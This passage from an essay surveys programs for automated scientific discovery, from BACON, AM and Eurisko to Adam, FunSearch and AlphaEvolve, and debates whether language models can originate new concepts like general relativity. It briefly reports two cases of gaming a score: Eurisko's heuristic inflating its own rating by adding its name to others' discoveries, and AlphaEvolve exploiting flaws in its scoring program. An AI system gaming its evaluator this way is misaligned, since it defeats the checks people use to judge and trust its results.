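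Simon and Newell forecast in a November 1957 banquet address in Pittsburgh, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected one to become world chess champion. The mathematician Richard Bellman thought the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and *Letter to the Editor* (Simon and Newell, 1958) acknowledges and answers his criticism. Bellman was right about the date. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, and EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture came 39 years after the speech. But Simon and Newell's forecast was still better than a forecast in 1967 that machines would never do such things would have been.

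### BACON and the planets

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Simon, Pat Langley and Gary Bradshaw developed a series of programs called BACON, after Francis Bacon, to find laws in tables of data. The programs' best-known result is Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit.

BACON needed little more than three rules for this task. If a quantity has the same value in every row, propose that it is constant. If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, calculate their product. In the table below, *D* is a planet's average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and *P* is the number of years it takes to complete an orbit.

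| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*. This is not constant, and it falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. That isn't constant either. It rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those two, which gives *D*³/*P*², and this has the same value for every planet. (The constant is 1 only because of the units. Simon and colleagues measured periods in days and got 7.5 millionths.)

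With one more decimal place, the values in the last column of the table above would range from 0.998 to 1.001, so a program that required exact equality would miss the law. The figures that Simon and colleagues gave BACON fit the law almost perfectly. They described these figures as data that Kepler might have gathered, and acknowledged that the program could ignore only small amounts of noise and could not recover if it generalised too far.

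BACON could also introduce quantities that were not in its data. Suppose an experimenter connects three wires in turn to one battery and measures currents of 2, 4 and 6, then gets 3, 6 and 9 with a second battery. The data identify the wires and batteries only by name. BACON gives each wire a number equal to its current with the first battery, and finds that the current with the second battery is always 1.5 times that number. The wires' numbers are their conductances, and the multipliers, 1 and 1.5, are the batteries' voltages. The current is always the product of conductance and voltage, which is a form of Ohm's law. BACON arrived at mass, specific heat and the refractive index in a similar way.

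Simon and colleagues thought many of BACON's laws were explanatory because they referred to hidden properties of things, such as conductance. The philosopher Mario Alai disagreed in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* (2004), comparing this to explaining why opium puts people to sleep by saying that it has a sleep-inducing power. BACON's laws did not explain what conductance is or what causes it. BACON also calculated atomic weights from chemical data, but only someone who already knew about atoms could recognize the numbers as atomic weights. Simon and colleagues agreed that the program had not discovered the atomic theory, though they found it hard to say what was missing.

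They also reported that BACON had found nothing new to science, so critics could object that its programmers had put the answer in. The philosopher Donald Gillies, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argued that such a program cannot decide for itself which data matter, which to relate to each other or what form of law to look for. In the Kepler example, people had made almost all of these decisions before the program started. The data had only two columns, and if each exponent can be 1, 2 or 3, there are nine ratios of the form *D*ᵃ/*P*ᵇ to try, which a person could check by hand in an afternoon. One of the columns was "distance from the Sun", which an astronomer would have had no reason to single out before Copernicus put the Sun at the center.

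Simon's *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995) reports that four of fourteen college students found the law when experimenters gave them the planetary figures without saying what they were. This further supports his claim that ordinary problem solving is enough to find the formula. But the students started from the same two columns, so the experiment doesn't show how anyone came to draw them up.

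The objection is easier to see in STAHLp, a chemistry program that Donald Rose and Langley wrote to model the discovery of oxygen. They gave it two beliefs from the 1770s. One was that mercury consists of calx of mercury (mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought metals gave off when heated. The other was that calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together, these imply that the calx consists of itself, phlogiston and the gas. Cancelling the calx from both sides leaves phlogiston and the gas equal to nothing. The program looked for the revision that would change the fewest other beliefs, and added the gas, which we now call oxygen, to one side of the first equation.

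Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, compare this with what Lavoisier had to do. Chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could enter into chemical combinations at all, so a gas did not belong in such an equation. Many believed that substances could dissipate into nothing, so an equation with nothing on one side need not have troubled them. The program's authors also picked two facts from a mass of conflicting observations. Lavoisier had first to count gases as chemical substances and to make weights balance. STAHLp began from there. (Battleday and Gershman call formulating the problem the "hard problem" of science, and solving it the easy one.)

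### DENDRAL, AM and Eurisko

Other programs of the period worked on questions whose answers nobody knew. From 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and colleagues at Stanford developed DENDRAL to work out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules up and measures the masses of the fragments. The same atoms can often form a great many molecules. DENDRAL generated possible structures, used chemists' rules to exclude most of them, predicted how each remaining one would break up, and compared the predictions with the measurements. Gillies thought that programs like this one, unlike BACON, made real discoveries. But chemists had supplied both the rules and the definition of a possible molecule.

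Douglas Lenat's AM, which he wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in the mid-1970s, was meant to find interesting concepts and conjectures in mathematics, with no such definite target. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from elementary set theory and hundreds of heuristics. Some heuristics scored how interesting a concept was. A concept scored well, for instance, if it had links to other high-scoring concepts, or if its examples were neither too easy nor too hard to find. Others were rules for what to do next, such as narrowing a concept that had too many examples, broadening one that had too few, or looking at extreme cases. AM kept a list of possible tasks and always worked on the one with the highest score.

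After about an hour of computing, AM had arrived at the whole numbers and arithmetic. It then examined how many divisors numbers have and singled out the primes, which have exactly two. It conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way, which is true, and that every even number is a sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had conjectured in 1742. It also singled out numbers with unusually many divisors for their size. The idea seemed new at first, but the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers decades earlier. AM could not prove any of its conjectures.

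Simon and colleagues examined AM closely and judged that its heuristics were not, in general, tailored to its results. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna were less favourable in "AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology" (1984). They compared Lenat's descriptions of the program and found them inconsistent. In places, the general principles he described seemed to hide special-purpose code, including at steps on which the famous results depended. A reader could not tell how much of the success came from the principles and how much from the details.

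Lenat and John Seely Brown replied the same year in "Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work". They admitted that a small change to AM's code could produce an important mathematical concept, and this mattered more than the criticism. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by changing the code. In Lisp, roughly, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the remainders are equal. Deleting just the comparison of first items gives a definition that matches any two lists of the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

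Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, so small changes to short Lisp programs often yield something that a mathematician would recognise. Lenat and Brown concluded that AM had relied on this fit between the language and the subject. As its concepts became more complicated, their definitions grew longer, small changes rarely produced anything worthwhile, and the discoveries stopped. AM's discovery of the primes, which nobody had built into the program, depended more than Lenat had realised on his choice of a representation in which elementary number theory was close to set theory.

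Lenat had meanwhile blamed AM's problem on a lack of new heuristics, since rules suited to sets were of little use for numbers. His next program, Eurisko, could modify its heuristics as well as its concepts. Its most famous success was in *Traveller*, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat used Eurisko to help design his fleets for the national tournament, which he won in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982. He regularly reviewed the program's results and discarded those he thought worthless, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win.

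Eurisko also revealed a problem with automatic measures of interest. It rated a heuristic partly by the valuable discoveries the heuristic had contributed to. One heuristic got a very high rating by adding its own name to the record of discoveries that other heuristics had made.

### Adam, the robot scientist

The programs above depended on people for their data. Ross King and colleagues built a robot called Adam that could do its own experiments, and described it in "The Automation of Science" (2009). Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions and that an enzyme must be responsible for each, but they did not know which genes carry the instructions for making some of these enzymes.

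Adam started from a logical model of yeast metabolism and databases of genes from other organisms. When the yeast gene for an enzyme was unknown, it looked for a gene for that enzyme in another species, then searched yeast for genes with a similar sequence. Each match became a hypothesis. Adam then deduced that, if the hypothesis were true, a strain without the gene would have trouble making certain substances, so supplying them should change how the strain grew. The robot took the right strains from a freezer, grew them with and without the substances, measured their growth every half hour or so, and analysed the results statistically. It could start more than a thousand experiments a day. In Peirce's terms, Adam did the abduction, the deduction and the testing.

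Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and the experiments supported 12 for which the team knew of no earlier evidence. King and colleagues searched the literature and found strong evidence for another six, which was missing from the robot's database. They also checked some of the new results by hand. In one case, laboratory tests on purified proteins confirmed that three different genes coded for the same enzyme, which would help explain why biologists looking for a single gene had failed for decades.

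The robot did choose some of its own steps. In work that King's group published in 2004, a predecessor picked the yeast experiments expected to give the most information for the least money, the sort of calculation Peirce had wanted scientists to make. This method reached a given accuracy at about a third of the cost of always doing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random.

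Adam showed that discovery programs can do more than rediscover what is already known. King and colleagues discussed Lovelace's objection and accepted that the new knowledge was modest, though not trivial. They had chosen yeast and the enzymes whose genes were unknown, and every hypothesis had the form "this gene codes for that enzyme". Adam found answers in this space of hypotheses that nobody had given it, but it could not propose that the space was the wrong one, as it would have been if some reactions needed no enzyme.

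### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Lenat had to write AM's heuristics by hand. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, took them from a language model. The model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the better ones for further development (Moradifam, 2026, *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*).

Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which can be explained with the card game *Set*. Every card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no "set", and the largest has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 6,561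 cards, and too many possible collections to check them all.

For FunSearch, the researchers wrote a short program that builds a collection by adding cards one at a time, skipping any card that would complete a set. They left out the function that decides the order in which to try the cards, and the language model wrote that function rather than the collection itself. A computer ran the program and counted the cards. The system then showed the model some of the better functions and asked for another, repeating this up to millions of times. Most of the proposals were useless, but this didn't matter because counting cards is quick and the count shows which functions are good. Eventually one function produced a collection of 512 cards; the previous record was 496.

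The winning functions were short pieces of code, so the researchers could read them. In work on a related problem, they noticed that one function treated certain groups of features symmetrically. They used this clue to narrow the search space to solutions with that symmetry, and the system then improved a long-standing estimate of how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of features increases.

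DeepMind's successor system, AlphaEvolve (2025), could rewrite whole programs instead of one function. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Its developers tried it on more than fifty open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

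These systems work as Simon described, generating candidates and testing them, guided by good heuristics. They also weaken one part of the objection to BACON and AM, because nobody at DeepMind wrote down which functions were likely to produce large cap sets. The model learned what to try from training on an enormous amount of human writing and code, which is closer to a scientist's education than to a programmer's hint. Humans still had to design the scoring carefully. When Tao and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, they found that it readily exploited flaws in the scoring program, such as too generous an allowance for rounding errors. Eurisko's self-promoting heuristic had exploited its scoring in much the same way forty years earlier.

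### Whether a representation can itself be searched for

Simon had two replies to the charge that his programs began with the right representation. The first was that scientists do too. Kepler had Copernicus's arrangement of the planets and Tycho Brahe's observations, and Newton had Kepler's laws. Rejecting BACON's discoveries because its representation was borrowed seems to require rejecting Kepler's as well. Simon wrote that discovery is incremental, and that an explanation of any one step has to take everything before it as given.

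This is partly right, but Kepler inherited much more than two columns of data, and much of it was no help. He spent years trying to fit the planets' orbits to the five regular solids, and looked for musical harmonies in their speeds. People and programs both start from inherited concepts, but they differ in how much irrelevant material somebody has removed first. Simon had met this problem in his own search for a law of word frequencies. He compared fitting a formula to the old recipe for rabbit stew, which begins with catching the rabbit, since the suitable data must be found first. He said that he had come across such data in the social sciences only once in his life.

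Simon's second, bolder reply was that scientists search several spaces, including those of observations, hypotheses and possible representations of the problem. He accepted that major discoveries often first require a new representation, such as differential equations, but thought that people find those by search too.

He and Craig Kaplan tested this in a 1990 paper, "In Search of Insight", using the domino puzzle on a chessboard missing two opposite corners. One graduate student in chemical engineering spent 18 hours on the puzzle and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. To succeed, people had to stop searching among arrangements of dominoes and start searching among ways of describing the board. Kaplan and Simon varied how easy the right description was to find by giving some people a blank board, others a coloured one, and others a board with the words "bread" and "butter"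 on alternate squares. People with the "bread" and "butter" board solved it fastest, presumably because the words draw attention to pairing. The most useful heuristic was looking for what stays the same in every failed attempt, which Asvin G. credits to experienced solvers.

So at least one famous flash of insight behaves like a search and becomes easier when something narrows it. That means Asvin G.'s example of conceptual innovation is not a clear counterexample to Simon's view. But the example is a small innovation, because the solvers already had the concepts of colour and pairing and only needed to see that they were relevant, whereas Euler's successors had to develop the vocabulary of graphs.

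A critic can also ask where the space of representations comes from. If somebody has to define it, the same objection applies to it. The space could instead include everything a programming language can express, which covers any representation a computer could use. But that space is so large that saying a discovery lies somewhere in it tells us almost nothing, just as saying that a book lies somewhere in the space of strings of letters doesn't explain how to write it. "All discovery is search" is then true no matter how discoveries are made, and the substance of Simon's view is the further claim that fairly general heuristics can find the good representations in a reasonable time.

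Simon illustrated problem selection with his own experience. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee divided money between maintaining its playgrounds and paying people to run activities on them. According to economic theory, officials should spend each extra dollar where it would do the most good. He saw that nobody was doing this, or could have, and he spent the next 52 years studying how people decide when they can't calculate the best answer. He thought his surprise had led him to the problem, and he and Deepak Kulkarni had already written a program, KEKADA, that responded to unexpected results by looking for their causes. It imitated the research that led Hans Krebs to discover how the body makes urea. Simon suggested that something like KEKADA could have found his Milwaukee problem, but admitted he was speculating, since nobody had worked out which heuristics it would need.

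In 1981 Simon and colleagues accepted a demanding test for their view. Until a program made at least one substantial and wholly new discovery, they wrote, critics could say that its programmers had given it the necessary knowledge. Adam met that test for a modest kind of hypothesis, and FunSearch met it for mathematical constructions. AM came closest to meeting it for representations, by getting from sets to numbers, but Lenat and Brown traced that success to Lenat's choice of Lisp.

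## The view that machines cannot originate new concepts

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn distinguished solving puzzles within a framework, which he called normal science, from replacing the framework, which he called a revolution. He thought scientists spend most of their time on normal science. They take the framework's concepts and methods for granted, and when they can't solve a puzzle, they usually blame themselves. They replace the framework only when failures pile up and someone offers an alternative.

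In the nineteenth century, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier studied two planets, Uranus and Mercury, whose orbits differed slightly from what Newton's laws predicted. He assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it must be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune almost exactly there. To explain Mercury's orbit, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist. Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity, a theory that no search among possible planets would have produced, because it treats gravity as a curvature of space and time rather than a force.

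Kuhn also thought that words change their meaning in a scientific revolution. For example, mass is always conserved in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. If Kuhn was right, nobody can state the new theory just by rearranging the old concepts. Someone who thinks machines only rearrange concepts can therefore accept that they solve extremely hard puzzles and still deny that they could have come up with relativity.

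### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, makes this case against large language models. He works at Google DeepMind, where he took part in developing the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, and he doesn't doubt that AI can solve hard puzzles. The "jump" comes from a letter in which Einstein drew discovery as a leap from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. The argument runs as follows:

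1. A scientist can reach a new theory by induction, deduction or abduction.
2. Einstein did not reach general relativity by induction, because almost no data contradicted Newton.
3. He did not reach it by deduction, because axioms are the assumptions from which deduction starts.
4. He therefore used abduction, and did so by imagining a physical experience.
5. Language models can do induction and deduction, but they have no mechanism for this kind of abduction, because they have no experience of the physical world.
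6. Language models therefore cannot invent a theory like general relativity.

The evidence for Newton's theory of gravity was very good. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet, Vulcan. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues did not measure the Sun's bending of starlight until 1919, four years after Einstein had finished general relativity. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from. Zahavy thinks it might have kept Newton's theory and added a planet, as Le Verrier did.

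The imagined experience began in 1907, when Einstein realised that someone falling off a roof would not feel gravity. In a related thought experiment, a physicist stands in a sealed lift in deep space while something pulls the lift upwards faster and faster. He lets go of a hammer and a coin. Nothing pulls on them, so the floor reaches both at the same moment, and they seem to him to fall side by side.

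A hammer and a coin also fall side by side on Earth, if there is no air. Newton's explanation is that the Earth pulls harder on the hammer, but the hammer is also harder to get moving, and the two effects cancel exactly. His theory doesn't explain why they cancel, though experimenters had confirmed that they do to about one part in a billion. In the lift, no such cancellation is needed. Since the physicist can't tell from inside whether the lift is accelerating or standing on a planet, Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which he called the equivalence principle. It also led to new predictions, such as that gravity must bend light, because a beam crossing the accelerating lift would hit the far wall slightly lower than it came in.

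Einstein needed eight more years to turn the equivalence principle into a theory. His friend Marcel Grossmann found the right mathematics by 1913, but wrongly concluded that it didn't give Newton's law when gravity is weak, which delayed them by two years. Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly develop the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, and that an AI system might catch Grossmann's mistake. But he denies that the model could have come up with the equivalence principle.

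Zahavy doesn't rule out that machines of some kind could originate new concepts. As a remedy, he proposes world models, which simulate an environment in which an AI agent can act. A video generator shows an apple falling because apples usually fall in its training videos. In a world model such as DeepMind's Genie, an agent can intervene, and Zahavy hopes that in later versions the agent could cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

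### The easy problem and the hard problem

Battleday and Gershman make a broader argument that doesn't depend on physical experience. Their easy problem is to find the best answer once somebody has decided what counts as an answer. To predict protein structures, for example, scientists specify the input (a sequence of amino acids), the output (a three-dimensional shape) and the score (the average distance between the predicted and true positions). Building a good predictor took a great deal of work even with the goal defined.

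The hard problem is setting up such a task. Scientists must decide which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it should satisfy, and they often find out halfway through that they chose wrongly. Battleday and Gershman write that great scientists are commonly "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems". Michael Faraday mapped the lines of magnetic force around magnets and wires, and James Clerk Maxwell turned these patterns into the mathematics of the electromagnetic field. AI Feynman, a modern program that finds formulas in data, needs a table in which somebody has already chosen the quantities and marked the one to explain, but Maxwell had no such table.

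They claim only that current algorithms can't solve the hard problem. They hope studying how scientists solve it will help people build programs that can.

### Whether data and deduction were really not enough

Einstein had something like an error signal, though it came from conflicting theories more than from data. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but according to special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, no effect can travel faster than light. One of the two theories had to change. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find such a contradiction in the literature, much as it finds a bug in code, but points out that finding a contradiction is different from resolving it.

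That is true, but knowing that Newtonian gravity contradicts special relativity also helps in judging the fixes. A good fix has to agree with special relativity, give Newton's law when gravity is weak, and make different objects fall at the same rate. Other physicists were working on the same contradiction, and by 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a consistent rival theory, but it got Mercury's orbit wrong. Zahavy considers this one anomaly too small to start the search for a new theory, yet it helped decide which theory succeeded. His premise about induction holds for a system that only fits curves to observations, but it is much weaker against one that also looks for consistency between theories.

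The premise about deduction depends on where the deduction starts. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and assumed that a particular kind of massless particle carries gravity. His derivation shows that the equations can be reached without the lift, but it doesn't show that anyone could have deduced them in 1915, because quantum field theory didn't exist then and Feynman knew which equations he was trying to reach.

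### Whether the jump needs a body

Balani and Panda's counterexample is Max Planck, who didn't need to imagine a physical sensation to propose in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in packets, each with an energy proportional to the radiation's frequency. In their account, he gave up the older assumption that energy is exchanged continuously because it implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy. This history is doubtful, because Planck found his formula by fitting it to new infrared measurements and introduced the packets some weeks later to justify it. Physicists mostly began to worry about the infinite energy afterwards. The example still counts against Zahavy's argument, because Planck did not imagine falling or being pushed in either version.

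Balani and Panda argue that a system will abandon a rule only when a mistake carries a physical penalty, and that language models lack one because they use no more energy on a false answer than on a true one. They haven't tested whether a machine with such a penalty would form better hypotheses. It is also unclear why the penalty has to be physical, since developers already penalise errors during training and search programs already discard candidates that fail.

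Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that at least one kind of abduction needs no physical interaction. This kind, "identity abduction", means recognising that two structures from separate lines of work are the same, often because a diagram or new notation makes the match visible. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an example, because Einstein identified the mass that gravity pulls on with the mass that resists being moved. Farmer proposes a system that would search for such matches between fields and then try to refute them, but presents it as a design to test.

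The appeal to experience doesn't explain why only Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle. People had always felt themselves fall, and physicists had known since Galileo that heavy and light objects fall together. Experience may have helped Einstein, but others had it too, and a world model would supply only that experience. An AI agent in a simulated lift would see a hammer and a coin reach the floor together, but it would still need a reason to run that simulation rather than another, and to treat the result as more than a coincidence.

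### Whether language models lack the mechanism

The argument depends on the premise that language models cannot make the jump, which Zahavy assumes more than he shows. He cites studies from 2024 in which models struggled with basic arithmetic, but those results are weak evidence about later models. He also compares language models to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. That thought experiment is about whether the man understands what he writes, and someone could accept that he doesn't and still wonder whether he might write down a new theory.

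Zahavy's claim also became narrower. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he accepts that language models can perform "ordinary" abduction, as a doctor does when picking the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms. He denies only that they can perform "manipulative" abduction, which means inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. The narrower claim is more plausible than saying they cannot perform abduction at all, but it is harder to test, because a critic can usually find some earlier text that resembles a machine's idea.

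Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to test whether models can give up the obvious answer, which is one part of the jump. In rough terms, one of their simple puzzles has three groups of objects, with an arrow from the first group to the second and another from the second to the third. The first and third groups have one object each, and the model has to fill in the second. The natural answer is one object again. The researchers then require that some operation rearrange the second group without disturbing the arrows, and they limit the group to three objects. The object that the first arrow points to has to stay where it is, so the group needs two more that can swap places.

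Three commercial models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra rules, and the right answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all 14 models in the study, the natural answer appeared only once in 13,300 attempts after the rules had excluded it. So language models don't simply get stuck on the most familiar completion. But the models were solving what Kuhn called puzzles, because Shi and colleagues supplied the rules and the form of the answer. They point out that Einstein's leap also involved proposing these.

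By 2026 developers were also combining language models with other tools, so a system could write a simulation, run it, and search for better hypotheses. Zahavy doesn't think this is enough. In his view, Sakana's AI Scientist, a system of AI agents that carries out research projects, recombines existing concepts, and AlphaEvolve needs a score to improve, which Einstein didn't have. He describes AlphaEvolve fairly, but the conflict between Newton's theory of gravity and special relativity suggests that Einstein had some standard too.

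Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, extends the argument to mathematics and doubts that there is a single ability to jump to new concepts. Évariste Galois introduced a new kind of object, the group of an equation, to explain why formulas solve some equations of the fifth degree but not others. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed entropy from physics to tell abstract systems apart. Alan Turing turned the work of a clerk following rules into a mathematical object. Gangloff thinks that skill at one of these probably doesn't carry over to the others.

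FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look for objects of a kind that people have already named, such as large cap sets. Nobody could have scored competing definitions of computation until someone thought of treating a clerk's routine as something to define. Gangloff concludes that if current systems only recombine existing pieces within a fixed type of candidate, they will never reach a new type, however long they run. He admits that he hasn't proved that current systems are limited in this way.

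There is reason to doubt this view for language models. A general language model can write any definition that someone could express in words, so Turing's is among its possible outputs. As with Simon's space of representations, a search might not find it. But the question becomes whether a model can pick a good concept out of countless useless ones, rather than whether it can produce a new one. Gangloff himself suspects that the difficulty in Turing's case is choosing what to formalise. That choice depends on research taste, which machines could have to a greater or lesser degree.

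### How much of science needs a new framework

Even if Zahavy is right, machines might still be able to do most of the research that people do now. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) think that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers extend or recombine what is already thinkable, and that AI is superb at this. They expect creating new conceptual frames to remain human work. Some of them built Denario, a system of AI agents for scientific research. Their estimate of the share of papers is an impression rather than a count, but Kuhn also thought that normal science takes up most scientists' careers.

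Battleday and Gershman disagree with the view that only a few people in a century take the step that machines can't. They think graduate students formulate new problems all the time, if modest ones, and that existing AI systems can't do even this. If the step is as rare as the first view holds, machines' inability to take it does little to protect most scientists from automation. Battleday and Gershman's view is easier to refute, because if every graduate student takes the step, there are many chances to check whether machines can too, any of which could prove the claim wrong.

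### The orbit experiment

The history of planetary motion also suggests a test that does not require a scientific revolution. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets, and Newton later identified the force that explained their motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the force behind them.

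Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems absent from its training data. The researchers then gave it a small number of correct gravitational forces and trained it to predict the rest. It predicted these poorly, although a few examples should have been enough if it had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance.

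Vafa and colleagues also used a program to find the formula that best matched the model's predicted forces. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and three left out distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that started from the true masses, positions and velocities.

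That comparison favoured the second model. The transformer's training data contained positions but no masses. A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit, for the same reason the hammer and the coin fall together, so a planet's mass would have been very hard to work out from its path. This may explain part of the failure, but it doesn't readily explain why distance was missing from the formulas.

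Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a better result by changing the model's design. The original model sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the model more stable. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. Its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account, when it could use 100 positions, but encoded the force almost perfectly when it could use only two.

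So the original failure wasn't a fixed limit of transformers. But Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need only two, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. The network never produced an equation. It also predicted distant positions better with the longer history, so anyone selecting only for accurate predictions would have chosen the Keplerian model. This supports Zahavy's point that reducing prediction errors need not lead to a deeper theory. It is weaker evidence about the best language models of 2026, since both experiments used small networks trained only on orbits.

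### Models that have never read about relativity

A modern language model has been trained on thousands of explanations of relativity, so if it derives the theory, it may just be reproducing them. To get around this, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in February 2026 to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

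Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how much the Sun should bend starlight. If a system's training text included everything published by 1911, it would already contain the idea that Zahavy considers the jump, and the system would only have to do the part that he thinks a machine could plausibly do. A test of the jump itself would need training text that stops before Einstein's 1907 paper.

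Several groups have trained models only on old text, though none of these models is close to a fair test. The table compares three of the models with a small modern one on a standard set of school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 per cent. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM and ran the comparison in *A Language Model from 1913*. A token is a word or part of a word.

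| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) | School science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 22 | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 54 | 43% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 260 | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | about 36,000 | 77% |

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closest to a test of discovery in physics. Hla used reinforcement learning to train one version, described in Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. That version scored 0.58 on his physics test, and a later one did better. But somebody had already picked out the observations that turned out to matter. The data that Simon and his colleagues gave BACON had the same problem. If the people or models scoring the answers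 know modern physics, training on their scores may also give GPT-1900 some of that knowledge.

Later knowledge also gets into the training text. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, so Hla trained another version without it. He also made a model with a slightly later cutoff. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*, this model's knowledge includes Planck's early work but not special relativity. If it were capable enough, it would suit a test of whether a machine could discover special relativity.

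Luo and colleagues tried hard to keep later knowledge out of TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes from scanned books. They trained it to follow instructions using answers made almost entirely of words from the original documents, because answers written by a modern model would have brought in modern language and ideas. They then measured the probability TypewriterLM assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to events after its cutoff, as it should, whereas a modern model assigned about the same probabilities to old and recent events. They can't rule out smaller leaks, and a single sentence about curved space could spoil the relativity test. Talkie, whose text was supposed to stop at the end of 1930, could name the US president in 1936.

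The models' weakness is a bigger problem. GPT-1900 does only somewhat better than guessing on easy school science and no better than guessing on a harder set, so its failure to discover relativity would not be evidence about whether language models can originate new concepts. These models are also better at recognising what someone in the past might have written than at writing it, and proposing a new theory requires writing. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to authentic answers, but could not compete with commercial models when they had to write their own.

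Larger models will help, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, were already training one at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. But the supply of old text is limited, and little of it is physics. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up about 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, and the collection is in English, while Einstein and most of the physicists he argued with published in German. A model could therefore fail because it had never seen the problem Einstein was working on. Success would be much more informative, provided that the answer could not be found in the training text or in the way the question was set.

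## The view that people must set the goals and understand the results

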